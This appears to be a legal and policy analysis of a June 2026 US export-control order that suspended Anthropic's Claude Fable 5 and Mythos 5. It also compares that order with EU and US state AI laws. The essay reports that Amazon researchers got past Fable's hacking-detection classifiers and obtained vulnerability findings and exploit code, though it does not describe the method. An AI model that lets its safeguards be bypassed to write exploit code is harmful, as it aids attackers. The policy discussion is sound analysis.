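California's Unfair Competition Law, which Attorney General Rob Bonta is relying on against OpenAI, caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But if a court counted 240,000 violations, roughly as in the Johnson & Johnson case, the maximum would reach $600 million, the same as the EU fine in the example.

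Older laws can also let authorities act sooner, as the Texas consumer law does. The US government went much further in June 2026, when it used export controls to take two AI models offline in a single evening.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking). Anthropic gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

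Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

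The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic was defending its own product, but researchers who have the Amazon report could repeat its comparison on other companies' models. The government may also have had evidence it did not share. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) criticizes the order's legal basis but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence.

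Commerce relaxed the order in a letter of 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

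### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

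The letter cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology and a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation covers a defined set of countries. Commerce nevertheless applied the licence requirement to Canadians as well as Russians, whether or not they worked in intelligence.

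It is also doubtful whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a question. The user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export-control bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked it.

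Commerce could answer that access lets a rival copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreign national in the United States does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, who ask far too few questions to copy a model. Commerce's argument would have been stronger if it had required licences only for bulk users or particular foreign laboratories.

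Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may decide there is nothing left to rule on.

### The order compared with the AI laws

Anthropic, like the maker of the Chinese companion app EchoMe, had to correct its product while it was off the market. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned this sequence in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether officials had first invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model, what evidence they had, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They also asked about the statute's interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control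 bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was required.

Spencer Fane notes that the final letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. In the EU, a model provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

But none of the American AI laws would have let an official stop Fable 5 that evening. Under California's SB 53, Anthropic probably would not have had to report the bypass, because it injured nobody. New York's act had not taken effect, and in Texas the attorney general would have had to wait 60 days before asking a court for an injunction.

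The Commission's powers began seven weeks after the order. If the Amazon report had appeared in September, the Commission could have considered an interim measure under its implementing regulation, but it would have needed evidence of an infringement as well as an urgent risk. A safeguard that someone can bypass does not prove an infringement, particularly if, as Anthropic argues, no developer can build a perfect one. The Commission would have had to show that Anthropic had done too little about a known systemic risk. Chinese regulators could have acted more easily against a service in China, because the deep synthesis rules let them require a suspension over a security risk without finding a violation.

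Commerce's speed would be valuable if a public model were helping attackers shut down a power grid. Here it seems to have achieved little, if Anthropic's tests were accurate, because the same help remained available from other models. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

### Requests backed by the threat of an order

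The order also affected companies that had not received one. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary framework for giving the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing". On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, although it had planned to open it to everyone. The government approved a broad launch in early July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. The article argues that developers now need the government's permission in practice.

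OpenAI agreed to this request, and nobody outside the government knows what would have happened if it had refused. But Commerce had taken a competitor's best models offline without warning two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite expected mild steps to work this way when a severe one is available. One company delaying one launch is weaker evidence than a published rule would be, but "de facto licensing" is a reasonable description if such requests become routine.

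The government's motives are harder to judge. It had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security mentions speculation that officials were targeting the company. The Center for American Progress shares this suspicion but concedes that another administration might have taken similar action over Mythos. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were also worried about other companies, although they treated OpenAI much more gently.

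The government completed the framework in August without publishing it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that it was still not public, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does restrict sharing and the EU's AI Office demands access to an American model, the developer might have to choose between a European fine and displeasing the government, which could send another letter.
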